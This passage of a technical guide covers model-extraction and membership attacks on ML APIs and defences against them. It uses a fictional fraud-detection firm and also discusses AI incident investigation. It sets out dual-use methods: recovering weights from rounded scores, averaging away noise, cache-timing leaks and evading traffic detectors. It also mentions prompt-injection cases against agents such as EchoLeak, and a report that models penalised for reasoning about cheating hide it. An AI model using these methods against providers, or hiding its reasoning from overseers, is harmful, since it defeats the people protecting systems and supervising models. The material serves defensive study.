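Here $M$ is the randomized training procedure, $D$ and $D'$ are any two datasets that differ in one record, and $S$ is any set of possible trained models. A small $\varepsilon$ means that training would produce nearly the same range of models without the record, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. The guarantee holds against every membership test, including future ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a test with a 1% false-positive rate can identify at most about 1.65% of members. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the formula sets no useful limit at that rate, although the real leakage may be far lower. Developers usually get the guarantee by capping each example's gradient and adding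 random noise, which makes the model less accurate. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016) trained a network to read handwritten digits. It was 98.3% accurate without privacy, 97% with $\varepsilon = 8$, 95% with $\varepsilon = 2$ and 90% with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Later methods lose less accuracy, but stronger privacy still requires more noise.

Removing duplicates is a cheaper first step because it leaves the training method alone and discards little information. Banaei and colleagues inserted some scientific papers several times and measured how many they could detect at a 1% false-positive rate, using the identical run for comparison:

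| Copies in training | Members caught |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

The figures for two or more copies are rough, since each is based on about 100 pairs, but the trend is clear. Duan and colleagues also found that membership tests performed worse on models trained on de-duplicated data.

A pipeline has to look for near-copies as well as exact ones, since a changed date or page header gives the same article a different hash. Removing duplicates also doesn't guarantee protection for a record that appears only once. The Thornwick payment was already unique, and its rare word gave it away. The firm could protect that household by ignoring any word that fewer than, say, 20 customers have used, but its model would then learn nothing from rare words.

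## What should a model API return, and how well do restrictions work?

Even if the fraud firm cleans its training data, its API's answers can reveal too much, so the firm has to decide which fields to return. The table lists ten things that a caller may receive or measure. (An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists.) The defaults are suggestions for an API open to any paying customer, and no standard prescribes them.

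| Field | Legitimate use | What it gives away | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The decision itself | Where the decision changes, after many queries | Return it |
| Top probability | Setting a cut-off, sending doubtful cases to a person | Weights of simple models, a guide for adversarial searches | Off; rounded on request |
| Full probabilities | Calibration, studying near misses | The same, plus better material for distillation and membership tests | Verified customers only |
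| Token log-probabilities | Measuring uncertainty, evaluating models | A guide for prompt-injection searches, membership of texts | Off |
| Adjustable token bias | Banning words, limiting answers to a list | Hidden log-probabilities, and through them the last layer | Fixed lists of allowed or banned words |
| Embeddings | Search, grouping similar texts | Much of the original text | Separate service; protect them like the text |
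| Explanations | Telling customers why a payment failed | Gradients, and so weights | Reasons in words, without numbers |
| Training loss | Checking that fine-tuning works | How likely a chosen answer is | Averages over many examples |
| Visible reasoning | Checking and debugging answers | Worked solutions for distillation | A summary |
| Response time | Monitoring the service | What other customers have sent | Separate caches for each customer |

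If a classifier has only two possible answers, the fraud firm can't hide the lower probability by returning only the top one, because the two add up to 1.

Response time can reveal what other customers have sent, and it is easy to overlook because developers don't deliberately return it. A server answers faster when it has recently processed a prompt with the same beginning and cached the intermediate results. If customers share that cache, one can send guesses at another's prompt and see which are answered faster. Zhou and colleagues describe an audit of 17 commercial providers in late 2024 that detected caching at eight of them, seven of which shared the cache between users. They also describe an attack on streamed answers that reconstructed 29% of the responses in commercial assistants' traffic. Each encrypted packet carried one token, so the attacker could work out the token's length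 from the packet's size.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic return

In late 2026, OpenAI still documents the two features that exposed its models' last layers in 2024. *Create chat completion* lists log-probabilities, which are off by default, and a logit bias of −100 to 100 for chosen tokens. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities whenever the model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no setting that turns reasoning off, so their callers can't get log-probabilities. Callers of GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can turn reasoning off. The guide presents this as a compatibility rule and gives no security reason for it.

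OpenAI also adds random characters to streamed answers by default, which hides the length of each token.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's API call Claude. The layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and logit bias. Claude's own API shows customers at most a summary of the model's reasoning. It sends the reasoning itself in encrypted form, and the customer's program sends it back with the next message. Anthropic says that for some accounts the API returns an error if the earlier messages have changed.

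A caller can estimate the log-probabilities an API leaves out by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each first token appears. If the model samples normally, a first token with a probability of 0.2 will appear about 200 times in 1,000 queries, give or take 13. This estimate is rough, and rare tokens would need far more queries.

### How much does rounding hide?

Suppose the fraud firm rounds its scores to one decimal place. The three queries that exposed its two-input classifier now return less exact numbers:

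| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | True score | Rounded score | Log-odds of the rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.622 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.924 | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.378 | 0.4 | −0.41 |

The shop calculates weights of about 1.79 and −0.81 and an offset of 0.41, while the real values are 2, −1 and 0.5. This copy is less accurate but still useful. For a returning customer with a new address, it gives a score of 0.80. The real model gives 0.818, which the API would round to 0.8.

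A fraudster can also use the copy when the inputs are measurements. For the blocked payment from a new customer 100 km away, both inputs must move by just over 0.844 to get past the copy. The real classifier requires a move of only 0.833, so the larger move gets the payment through.

More queries reveal more about the weights because each rounded score narrows the range of possible weights. A score of 0.9 means the probability is between 0.85 and 0.95, so the log-odds are between 1.73 and 2.94. Each query on a different payment adds another range, and the weights must fit all of them.

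The best queries are at the points where the rounded score changes. For new customers, it changes from 0.6 to 0.7 at 6.0 km, where the log-odds are 0.619, and from 0.8 to 0.9 at 61.7 km, where the log-odds are 1.735. The log-odds therefore rise by 1.116 over 55.7 km, or 2.00 per 100 km, which is the true weight. A binary search finds each change to within 100 metres in about ten queries, so about 20 queries recover this weight despite the rounding. Labels alone would give only one such point, which isn't enough to find the scale of the weights.

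### Adding noise

Random noise has a similar weakness if the server draws new noise for every query. Averaging $M$ answers to the same query divides the noise's standard deviation by $\sqrt{M}$. If the firm adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the fraud logit, a shop can reduce that to 0.05 by sending the same payment 100 times and averaging the results.

Wang and colleagues designed Caliber, published in August 2026, to let a provider choose how much damage the noise does. Ordinary accounts receive clean scores, and accounts suspected of extraction receive noisy ones. The same noise can ruin one model and barely affect another, so Caliber measures it relative to the model:

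$$v = \frac{\sigma^2}{S^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $S$ is the median gap between the model's two highest logits. The provider chooses what share of its normal accuracy the model should keep, and a curve fitted to test data gives the matching $v$. On eight language models answering multiple-choice questions, accuracy differed from the target by 1.4% on average.

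The researchers then tried to copy the models. They added noise to an image classifier's scores, aiming to keep about 75% of its accuracy, which fell from 64.0% to 47.2%. Three copies trained on the noisy scores reached 49.3% to 51.5%, compared with 59.7% to 61.0% for copies trained on clean scores. The copies trained on noisy scores were more accurate than the noisy classifier because training on many images averages out some of the noise.

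In another experiment, three smaller language models were trained on a larger one's scores for 12,042 questions. Clean scores raised their accuracy by 7.0, 3.1 and 3.6 percentage points. With noisy scores, the weakest model gained 2.3 points and the other two became less accurate.

Caliber did face an attacker who adapts. This attacker knew about the noise and averaged repeated queries for each image:

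| Queries per image | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 54.3% |
| 4 | 56.9% |
| 8 | 59.2% |
| 16 | 60.4% |

A copy made without any noise reached 60.5% accuracy in this experiment, so the defence forced the attacker to send about 16 times as many queries. When the server instead derived the noise from the input, so that a repeated query returned the same numbers, sixteen repeats produced a copy with only 50.3% accuracy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could reword or slightly alter each input to get fresh noise, but they didn't test this. At the fraud firm, changing the delivery distance by ten metres might be enough to do so.

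Noise is a bad choice for the fraud firm in any case. At the 75% setting, if the firm wrongly suspected a shop, the classifier would lose a quarter of its accuracy for that shop, while its answers still looked normal. The shop would then block honest customers and ship goods to thieves. Wang and colleagues advise providers not to use the method in safety-critical systems and to check whether their detector flags some groups of users unfairly.

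### Query limits and traffic monitoring

Limiting each account's queries works best when the API also returns little information. At 10,000 queries a day, a typical image attack by Ilyas and colleagues would take just over a day if the API returned every score, and about nine months if it returned only the top answer. A shop can copy the two-input classifier with three queries, so no workable limit protects it.

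An attacker can also spread queries over many accounts, so providers look for patterns in their traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, judged queries in batches of 1,500, because a single extraction query often looks ordinary. Their detector turns each query into an embedding and compares the batch with normal traffic:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = k_{\text{batch}} + k_{\text{normal}} - 2k_{\text{between}}$$

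Here $k_{\text{batch}}$ and $k_{\text{normal}}$ are the average similarity of two queries within each group, and $k_{\text{between}}$ is the average similarity of queries from different groups. If all three are 0.6, the result is 0. If $k_{\text{between}}$ falls to 0.5, the result is 0.2. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing batches of normal traffic with each other, so it needs no examples of attacks.

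The researchers tested 14 combinations of attack queries and normal queries, from four extraction methods. The false-alarm rate was 0.3%.

| Share of the batch from the attacker | Batches detected |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

Tests of this detector also included adaptive attackers, but only two kinds and on one dataset of film reviews. Both kinds chose queries that looked more like normal traffic. When 5% of the queries in a batch came from the attacker, the detection rate fell from 84% to 70% for one kind and 78% for the other. When the share was 10% or more, the detector still caught every batch. Choosing queries this way also lowered the accuracy of the attackers' copied models from 76.4% to about 67%. Liu and colleagues note that a stronger attacker could paraphrase queries or choose them from a larger pool.

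These are good results for such a simple method, but real traffic would be harder. The normal queries in each test usually came from one dataset, such as film reviews or news articles, while customers of a general-purpose API ask about many subjects. All the tests were offline. Even with a 0.3% false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false. If one batch in 1,000 contains an attack, the provider gets about three false alarms for each real one.

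The detector also works poorly on small batches. In tests on five of the combinations, with 5% of queries from the attacker, it caught 74.4% of batches of 1,500 but only 1.2% of batches of 100. The average account in the campaigns against Claude had about 670 interactions, so the provider would have to pool accounts to fill a batch of 1,500, which would dilute the attack with honest queries.

An attacker can also corrupt the sample of normal traffic, much as they might corrupt training data. When attack queries made up 5% of that sample, the false-alarm rate rose to 62.7%.

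Diao and colleagues propose making extra accounts less useful instead of detecting them. A language model uses random numbers to choose between possible answers. The server would derive these numbers from the topic of a question and how many times the account has asked about it. Any one account gets normal, varied answers, but 100 accounts asking similar questions get closely related ones. In the simplest version, all 100 accounts receive the same list of answers, so the attacker pays for 100 lists and learns no more than from one. For a student model trained on these answers, the gap between performance on its training data and on new questions is then about ten times larger than with independent answers. In the experiments, student models did worse at mathematics and programming. The protection depends on the accounts' questions overlapping, so it is weaker against someone copying a wide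 range of abilities.

### Identity checks and watermarks

Identity checks make each extra account harder to open. The fraud firm could require a company registration and a bank account in the same name, which would make a campaign with thousands of accounts difficult. Providers whose customers resell access know less about who is using the model. OpenAI asks developers to send a stable identifier for each of their own users, preferably a hash of a username or email address, so that it can trace abuse to one person. But a developer who is running the extraction can invent identifiers. Identity checks also don't stop a registered shop from copying the model.

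A *watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. In one method that Zhou and colleagues describe, the server uses each token to pick a "green" set containing a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, and slightly raises the logits of those tokens for the next choice. A detector then counts the green tokens, $g$, in a text of $T$ tokens:

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

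If half the vocabulary is green, a text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens by chance. With 130, $z$ is 4.2, and a score at least that high would occur by chance in about one in 90,000 texts.

The pattern can survive distillation. Diao and colleagues cite work showing that a model trained partly on watermarked text picks up traces that a statistical test can find. A provider could use these traces as evidence against a company that copied its model, but only after the copying has happened. Zhou and colleagues cite an attack in which ordinary queries revealed enough about some watermarks to remove them or forge them on other text. Anthropic's text watermark may be missing on some models if the caller changes the settings that control randomness.

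### How rarely researchers test defences on real services

No published results show how Caliber or the traffic detector performs on a live commercial API, which is typical of defences. In a November 2026 review of 120 studies, Zhou and colleagues found that 45 of the 70 attack and measurement studies (64%) included a production service, compared with 15 of the 50 defence studies (30%).

Part of the gap exists because 30 of the 50 defences work only if the provider installs them. Outside researchers therefore usually can't test them on a live service, whereas anyone with an account can test an attack. The sample is also not exhaustive, and the review includes only representative studies of jailbreaks and prompt injection. Still, a firm choosing a defence will often have no evidence of how it performs with real customers.

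Tests against adaptive attackers are also uncommon. Of 20 defences meant to keep models to their rules, five had a full test, seven a partial one and eight none. Zhou and colleagues cite a later study that broke all 12 jailbreak and prompt-injection defences it tried. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

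### Is hiding information a real defence?

The same thing had happened with defences against adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on *gradient masking*, which makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker but doesn't correct the mistakes they would have helped to find. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

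Rounding the fraud firm's scores is a simple kind of gradient masking. To estimate the weight on distance for the payment from 100 km away, a shop might ask about 90 km and 110 km. Both scores round to 0.9, so the gradient appears to be zero. But if the shop asks about 0 km and 200 km, it gets 0.6 and 1.0, which shows that the score rises with distance. Giving the customer a year's history lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.8. The shop now knows the sign of both weights, which is all it needs for the sign step.

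No known method fully prevents extraction or adversarial examples, so it is still worth making attacks more expensive. At the 2018 prices used earlier, a thief trying to get one \$250 payment through might pay \$28 for a typical image attack when the API returns scores, but not \$6,480 when it doesn't.

The value of hiding scores depends on the firm's goal. If the firm wants to know whether its classifier resists manipulation, Athalye and colleagues are right, and hidden scores should not count as a defence. Testers should have full access, because an attacker may steal the model file or build a copy. If the firm wants to make model theft or fraud less profitable, hiding scores helps by raising the attacker's costs, but the firm should compare the increase with what the attacker stands to gain. For small models, the cost is low relative to the gain. Tramèr and colleagues copied a two-class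 logistic model from labels alone for about \$1, and a fraudster can use one copy for any number of stolen cards.

Privacy needs a stricter standard, because a leaked medical record can harm the patient even if the attack was difficult. Hiding scores makes membership tests harder, but only a method such as differential privacy limits how well every such test can work.

### What honest callers lose

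Suppose a shop earns \$10 on an honest \$250 sale and loses \$250 on a fraudulent one. It should accept a payment only if the probability of fraud is below 10/260, or about 3.8%. If the firm rounds scores to one decimal place, payments with a 1% and a 4.5% chance of fraud both appear as 0.0. The shop should accept the first and refuse the second, but it can't tell them apart. If it gets only a label based on the firm's cut-off of 0.5, it will also accept payments with a much higher chance of fraud, up to nearly 50%.

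The firm could let each shop choose its own cut-off and still return only labels. But a shop could then find a payment's exact score by sending it repeatedly with different cut-offs, halving the possible range each time, just as callers used logit bias to recover hidden log-probabilities. Limiting each shop to one cut-off change a month would prevent most of this.

Customers also need scores to check that a model is *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the payments scored 0.8 are fraudulent. Outside researchers need them to measure memorisation, bias and uncertainty, and customers can use them to check which model a provider is running. Zhou and colleagues describe a mid-2024 audit of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, in which 11 gave different outputs from the published weights. That audit needed only text, but such checks are harder when a provider hides everything else.

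Tiered access can reduce these losses. The fraud firm might give labels to every customer, rounded scores to shops that have passed an identity check and signed a contract, and exact scores to auditors who work on a fixed set of test payments. Researchers would need a published application process that gives reasons for refusals, since a provider that chooses its own examiners can leave out its critics. An attacker may steal a verified shop's API key, so the higher tiers also need query limits.

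The code for the two customer tiers can be short:

```python
def build_answer(p_fraud, account):
    answer = {"label": "honest" if p_fraud <= 0.5 else "fraud"}
    if account.tier == "verified":
        answer["score"] = round(p_fraud, 1)
    return answer
```

The function adds only permitted fields to a new answer. If it instead deleted forbidden fields from the model's full output, a library update that added a field could leak that field to every customer. An account with a missing or misspelled tier gets only the label. As the comparison is written, a NaN score also produces "fraud", so the shop blocks the payment.

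## How should the causes of an AI incident be investigated?

Even if the fraud-detection firm cleans its data and limits what its API returns, some attacks will still succeed, and some failures will have other causes. Suppose that after the May retraining, banks start reversing far more of the payments that the classifier approved. Unless the firm finds out why, it may fix the wrong problem.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

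The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, defines an *AI incident* as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. A *near miss* is an event that almost caused harm.

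If the classifier approves a stolen card and the shop ships the goods, that is an incident. If a warehouse worker gets suspicious and cancels the order before it ships, that is a near miss. A weights file that any account can overwrite is a hazard, even if nobody has tampered with it.

Definitions differ on whether near misses count as incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts them, while the OECD's definition and the EU AI Act's "serious incident" cover only harm that has happened. They also found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries have them. Near misses are worth investigating because they can have the same cause as incidents that do harm. For example, an order cancelled before it shipped may have gone through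 the same faulty model as the orders that did ship.

Sidhu and colleagues also list as unsettled whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. The fraud firm can investigate all its bad approvals together until evidence shows they have different causes.

### Is there such a thing as a root cause?

*Root-cause analysis* is a structured inquiry into why a failure happened, meant to prevent a recurrence. A root cause is usually the factor that started the chain of events, or one whose removal would have prevented the failure. Contributing factors, such as those behind the March LiteLLM attack, are each only part of the cause.

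Safety engineers object that complex failures seldom have a single root cause. The false \$680 report raised the toy classifier's cut-off, but the loss also depended on a reviewer missing the report, a release test passing the bad model, and the shop making no other check before shipping. The thief would have got nothing if any of these had been different, so picking one as the root cause is partly a matter of choice.

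Investigators also tend to stop at a cause that is convenient to blame. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long criticised investigations that end with the person closest to the accident and leave out the managers who set that person's workload. Palcuie similarly argues in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a 2026 talk about keeping Anthropic's services running, that a bad code change is never the whole explanation, because the company's processes also let it through. QCon San Francisco's *It's Never the Thing That Broke* (2026), a summary of another talk, adds that failures often come from changes that interact in unexpected ways.

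Defenders of root-cause analysis reply that the method does not limit an inquiry to one cause, and that a competent investigator also asks what led to a human error. An inquiry has to stop somewhere, and it makes sense to concentrate on factors the firm can change. Some faults are also simple. If an input check lets NaN through, rewriting one line fixes the check.

The method is sound, as its defenders argue, but critics are right that people often misuse it. A workable rule is to keep investigating until the firm can explain how the fault arose and why each safeguard failed to stop it.

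### What the standard methods find and miss

In the **repeated "why"** method, the investigator asks why the failure happened, then asks why about each answer, traditionally five times. For example, the shop shipped to a thief because the payment scored below 0.5. It scored below 0.5 because the cut-off had risen to \$300, and the cut-off had risen because the training table contained a false report, which a reviewer had approved. The method takes minutes and often gets past the obvious symptom, but it follows only one line of causes. Asking why the release test passed would lead to a different cause.

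**Fault trees.** A fault tree starts with the failure and works backwards through every combination of events that could produce it. Suppose a poisoned model can reach the shops only if the reviewer approves the false reports (a 20% chance), the quarantine ends before the cardholder complains (30%), and the release test misses the damage (10%). If these are independent, the chance of all three is

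$$0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.006$$

or 0.6%. But suppose the firm takes its test payments from the same shops' reports. The false labels are then in the test as well, and the test counts the poisoned model's mistakes as correct answers. If it therefore always misses the damage, the overall chance is 6%, ten times higher. A fault tree is good at showing combinations, but its numbers can be badly wrong if the investigator overlooks a shared weakness like this one.

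**HFACS.** The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which comes from aviation, sorts causes into four levels. At the fraud firm they might look like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | The reviewer approved 900 reports in an afternoon without reading them |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Retraining was due to start that evening |
| Unsafe supervision | A manager had assigned one person to the job |
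| Organisational influences | The firm rewarded teams for retraining quickly |

These levels lead investigators to look beyond the reviewer and let an organisation compare many incidents. They work less well for the flawed release test, which did what its programmers intended. Putting a factor in a category also doesn't show that it caused the failure.

Leveson's Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) treats an accident as a failure of control. Investigators map the people, rules and software that had to keep the system safe. For each safeguard, they ask why it failed and why the people responsible thought their decisions were reasonable at the time.

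Suppose the fraud firm had cut its quarantine from 60 days to 14 in March because shops complained that the classifier was slow to learn about new fraud, and that the product team didn't know reviewers relied on the longer wait to receive bank disputes. Of the methods here, CAST is the most likely to uncover that misunderstanding. It also takes the most time and needs cooperation from managers who may not welcome the questions. It doesn't measure how much each factor contributed.

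### A framework for AI agents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted this kind of analysis to AI systems that act through tools. They divide possible causes into three types:

- *System factors* come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data and methods, its standing instructions, and the *scaffolding*, which is the code that connects the model to users and tools.
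- *Contextual factors* come from the particular use, such as an unclear task, a tool with too many permissions, or a web page containing a prompt injection.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. Ezell and colleagues use the term to describe behaviour and don't assume that an agent has a humanlike mind.

Suppose the fraud firm's language-model assistant reads a letter from a stranger and then refunds \$250 to the wrong person. Each type of cause calls for different evidence:

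| Type | Possible cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System | An update removed the check that the payment belongs to the shop | Source code, change log, scaffolding logs |
| Contextual | The letter contained hidden instructions | The exact text the model received, the tool's permissions and its state before and after |
| Cognitive | The model treated the stranger's claim as a verified fact | The model's written reasoning, answers and actions |

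More than one row may be true. The letter may have contained an injection that worked only because the check was missing.

The framework generates hypotheses but doesn't prove them. Ezell and colleagues applied it to EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email extract private data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. They couldn't tell from public information whether the model had failed to recognise the hidden commands as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway. Developers hold most of the evidence that could settle such questions, so the framework is much more useful to an investigator with access to their logs.

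### A procedure

An investigation at the fraud firm could go through seven steps:

1. Contain the harm without destroying evidence. Return to the previous model or to manual checks, but first copy the current system and pause the automatic deletion of logs.
2. Freeze the exact versions of the weights, training data, code, libraries, prompts, tools and settings, and record their hashes.
3. Build a timeline from records rather than memory. Include every change to the system, and date each failure by when it happened rather than when someone reported it.
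4. List rival causes and write down what each one predicts.
5. Test them by replaying the affected inputs and changing one component at a time.
6. Find out why each safeguard failed to stop the problem.
7. Give each fix an owner, a deadline and a test that will fail if the problem returns.

The dating rule matters because bank disputes arrive weeks after the payments they concern. A surge of complaints in June may be about payments from early May, and a firm that looks only for changes made in June would miss the change that caused them.

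Containment can also hide the cause. If the firm restores April's weights and code together and the losses stop, it has protected the shops but still doesn't know which change caused them. It can find out by replaying the payments on the frozen copies.

### Poison, a code change or smarter fraudsters?

The timeline shows that on 1 May the firm installed the newly trained weights and updated the serving program to subtract delivery charges from each payment before scoring it. Investigators therefore can't separate the effects of the two changes by timing. Fraudsters may also have changed their methods in the same month.

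In the one-input classifier, any of these could get a thief's \$250 order approved:

- If the false \$680 report has poisoned the training data, the score has fallen from 0.57 to 0.38.
- If the serving program now subtracts a \$40 delivery charge, the old weights receive \$210 instead of \$250. The fraud logit is −0.1 and the score is 0.48.
- If fraudsters have learned to split or shrink their orders, they send \$210 payments in the first place. April's classifier would also have scored those at 0.48.

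The investigators collect 200 fraudulent payments from May. The classifier normally catches 90% of frauds but caught only 120 of these, or 60%. The sample has to include the frauds the classifier blocked, which the firm confirms with the card issuers. If the sample contained only missed frauds, almost any other model would seem better, because different models make different mistakes.

Before running anything, the investigators write down the share of the 200 frauds that each setup should catch if there is only one cause:

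| Setup | Poisoned reports | Preprocessing change | Adaptive fraudsters |
|---|---|---|---|
| April weights, April code | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| April weights, May code | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| May weights, April code | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Weights retrained without the suspect reports, May code | 90% | 60% | 60% |

Suppose the four results, from top to bottom, are 78%, 78%, 60% and 77%. No column matches.

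April's complete system catches 78% of May's frauds instead of the usual 90%, so new methods of fraud probably explain about 12 points of the 30-point fall. The code change makes no difference to these payments, perhaps because most had free delivery. The new weights lower the detection rate by another 18 points, and removing the suspect reports restores 17 of them. If a firm investigated only the poisoning and deleted the reports, its losses would stay high.

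To check this conclusion, the investigators should also remove the same number of randomly chosen reports and retrain. If that raises the catch rate as much, the improvement didn't come from removing the suspect reports in particular. If training involves randomness, they should repeat each retraining several times to see how much the results vary by chance. They also need to replay honest payments, because a classifier can catch more fraud just by blocking more payments overall.

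Even a clear result doesn't show that a shop lied, because a fault in its software that labelled disputed payments as honest would produce the same numbers. To establish intent, the firm would need other evidence, such as bank records or signs that one person controls several shops.

The investigators still have to explain why the safeguards failed. The shortened quarantine let the reports in before the disputes arrived, and the release test used labels from the same reports. The firm could assign one engineer to restore the 60-day wait and another to build a test set from bank-confirmed payments. It could also run April's frozen model on each month's frauds, where a falling catch rate would be an early warning of new fraud methods.

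### What makes models harder to investigate

Unlike the toy classifier, which always gives the same score for the same payment, a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a single replay is weak evidence. Suppose the assistant issues the wrong refund in 30 of 100 replays with the stranger's letter, and in 2 of 100 with a harmless letter of the same length. The letter clearly matters, but an investigator who replayed the original only once would have had a 70% chance of not seeing the wrong refund. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) automates this approach by rerunning a step many times and measuring how the distribution of outcomes changes.

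Reading the record of a failed run is no substitute for such tests. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) examined 9,199 successful attacks on agents in a safety benchmark. Responses from online services carried 84.9% of them, but 84.6% of the benchmark's labelled task pairs delivered the attack that way, so the high share does not show that such responses are especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, there was no clear difference between service responses and local files.

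One recommended method is to freeze the system partway through a run, change only the part of its history under suspicion, and let it continue. An investigator could repair an earlier error, insert one, replace a document with harmless text of the same length, or present the same words as coming from a different source. The investigator must also restore the system's surroundings to match the point where the replay starts. For example, if the assistant has since sent a refund, the account balance must be reset to what it was before the refund.

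Restoring a system exactly is hard, and comparing restored copies only with each other can miss errors. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and ran a fixed program instead of a model. With a 20% failure rate, copies restored from the same snapshot and given the same random seed always agreed with each other, but differed from the original run in 20 of the 24 cases. A seed produces a fixed sequence of random numbers, and the snapshot had not recorded how far along the sequence the original run was. Once the researchers saved that position as well, all 24 matched the original.

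**Silent version changes.** A provider may update a hosted model without changing its name, and the surrounding prompts and tools may change too. According to QCon San Francisco's summary, the system may have changed by the time an investigation ends. The fraud firm should ask for a fixed model version where the provider offers one and save the exact inputs and outputs. It can also send the same test prompts every day and look for sudden changes in the responses. If the old version is gone, the firm can still test the new one, but a clean result won't show what the old one did.

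Deleting one training example may change nothing when hundreds of others teach the same behaviour, so investigators need to remove whole groups by source, date or content. Sometimes the cause is a combination of data, as in Clarke and colleagues' experiment with the German answers. Removing either the suspicious lists or the clean ones would have prevented the behaviour, so a removal test alone would make both seem equally responsible.

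**A model's account of itself.** An investigator can ask the assistant why it made the refund, but the answer may be plausible but wrong. Ezell and colleagues note that even the reasoning a model writes before acting doesn't always match how it produced its output, and that penalising models for reasoning about cheating can lead them to hide it. The explanation is still worth testing. If the assistant says it made the refund because the customer had passed an identity check, the investigator can remove that check from the record and replay the case several times. If the refunds continue at the same rate, the explanation is probably wrong.

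### Can language models do the investigating?

By 2026, language models were very good at collecting evidence. Palcuie describes a New Year's Eve incident in which Claude investigated server errors. It traced them to requests containing exactly 22 images, found about 200 accounts sending them, and connected those to roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same period. Claude concluded that this was fraud, whereas Palcuie would have reported an ordinary bug.

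Claude was much less reliable at identifying causes. When a cache of intermediate results fails, Anthropic's servers have to repeat a lot of work, and requests and errors rise together on a graph. Claude blamed extra demand and recommended more servers, although the broken cache was the cause. Palcuie corrected this mistake six or seven times. Adding the lesson to Claude's instructions fixed that case but didn't stop it from confusing correlation with causation in others.

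Anthropic's *Claude on call* gives a more favourable account of using Claude for a narrower job, investigating failures in the company's system for building and testing code. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Anthropic says Claude isn't always right the first time and that engineers guide the investigation, but gives no accuracy rate.

Controlled tests show a similar gap between finding the faulty part and explaining the failure. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,000 AI investigations of faults in a system made of many small services. The best setup, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, named a faulty service in 90.0% of cases. In those cases, its map of how the fault spread between services scored only 0.67 out of 1.

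The researchers also examined the failed investigations by that setup and by the same setup with Qwen3.5-Plus, a cheaper model:

| Mistake | Sonnet (50 failures) | Qwen (104 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't test a claimed link between services | 54% | 68% |
| Trusted the most obvious signal | 42% | 33% |
| Kept an early theory despite contrary evidence | 28% | 35% |
| Made no comparison with a healthy period | 26% | 52% |
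| Didn't check that the cause came before the symptom | 4% | 9% |

Failed investigations also took more steps than successful ones, so a long report isn't a sign of a good diagnosis.

A correct answer may also be a lucky guess. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) tested models on data-system faults that raise no error, similar to the fraud firm's preprocessing change. In one case, a program used the previous day's exchange rates, and a dashboard showed revenue of \$124 million instead of \$127 million. Seven commercial models found the right cause 48% of the time on average. In about 18% of those correct answers, the model had inspected less than half of the evidence needed to support its answer. The 18% figure may be somewhat high, because the grader accepted only one path of evidence for each fault.

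Automatic scoring can miss a wrong answer that sounds right. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) describes a model that correctly identified a broken file-upload service but blamed a general server or database fault, when the cause was a change to the load balancer's settings. The answer still scored well because its wording resembled the reference answer.

Better procedures can reduce some of these weaknesses. Lu and colleagues added prompts and tools that made the models look at what data was available, compare it with data from a healthy period and check their conclusions against the evidence. Accuracy rose in all 14 setups they tried, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, but in a repeated test on 400 incidents it rose only from 43.5% to 52.5%. The models in these studies are older than the best ones available in late 2026, so current systems may do better. But *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World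 Telemetry Data?* (2026) cites a test of five models in which the main errors persisted in the more capable ones and better prompts alone didn't fix them.

Another approach is to have several AI analysts work separately. In the system described in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), designed for heavy-vehicle software, one analyst uses fault trees, another uses repeated "why" questions and related methods, and a third examines the source code. The system then produces a ranked list of possible causes. This should widen the search, but agreement between the analysts is weak evidence if they all use the same model and share its blind spots.

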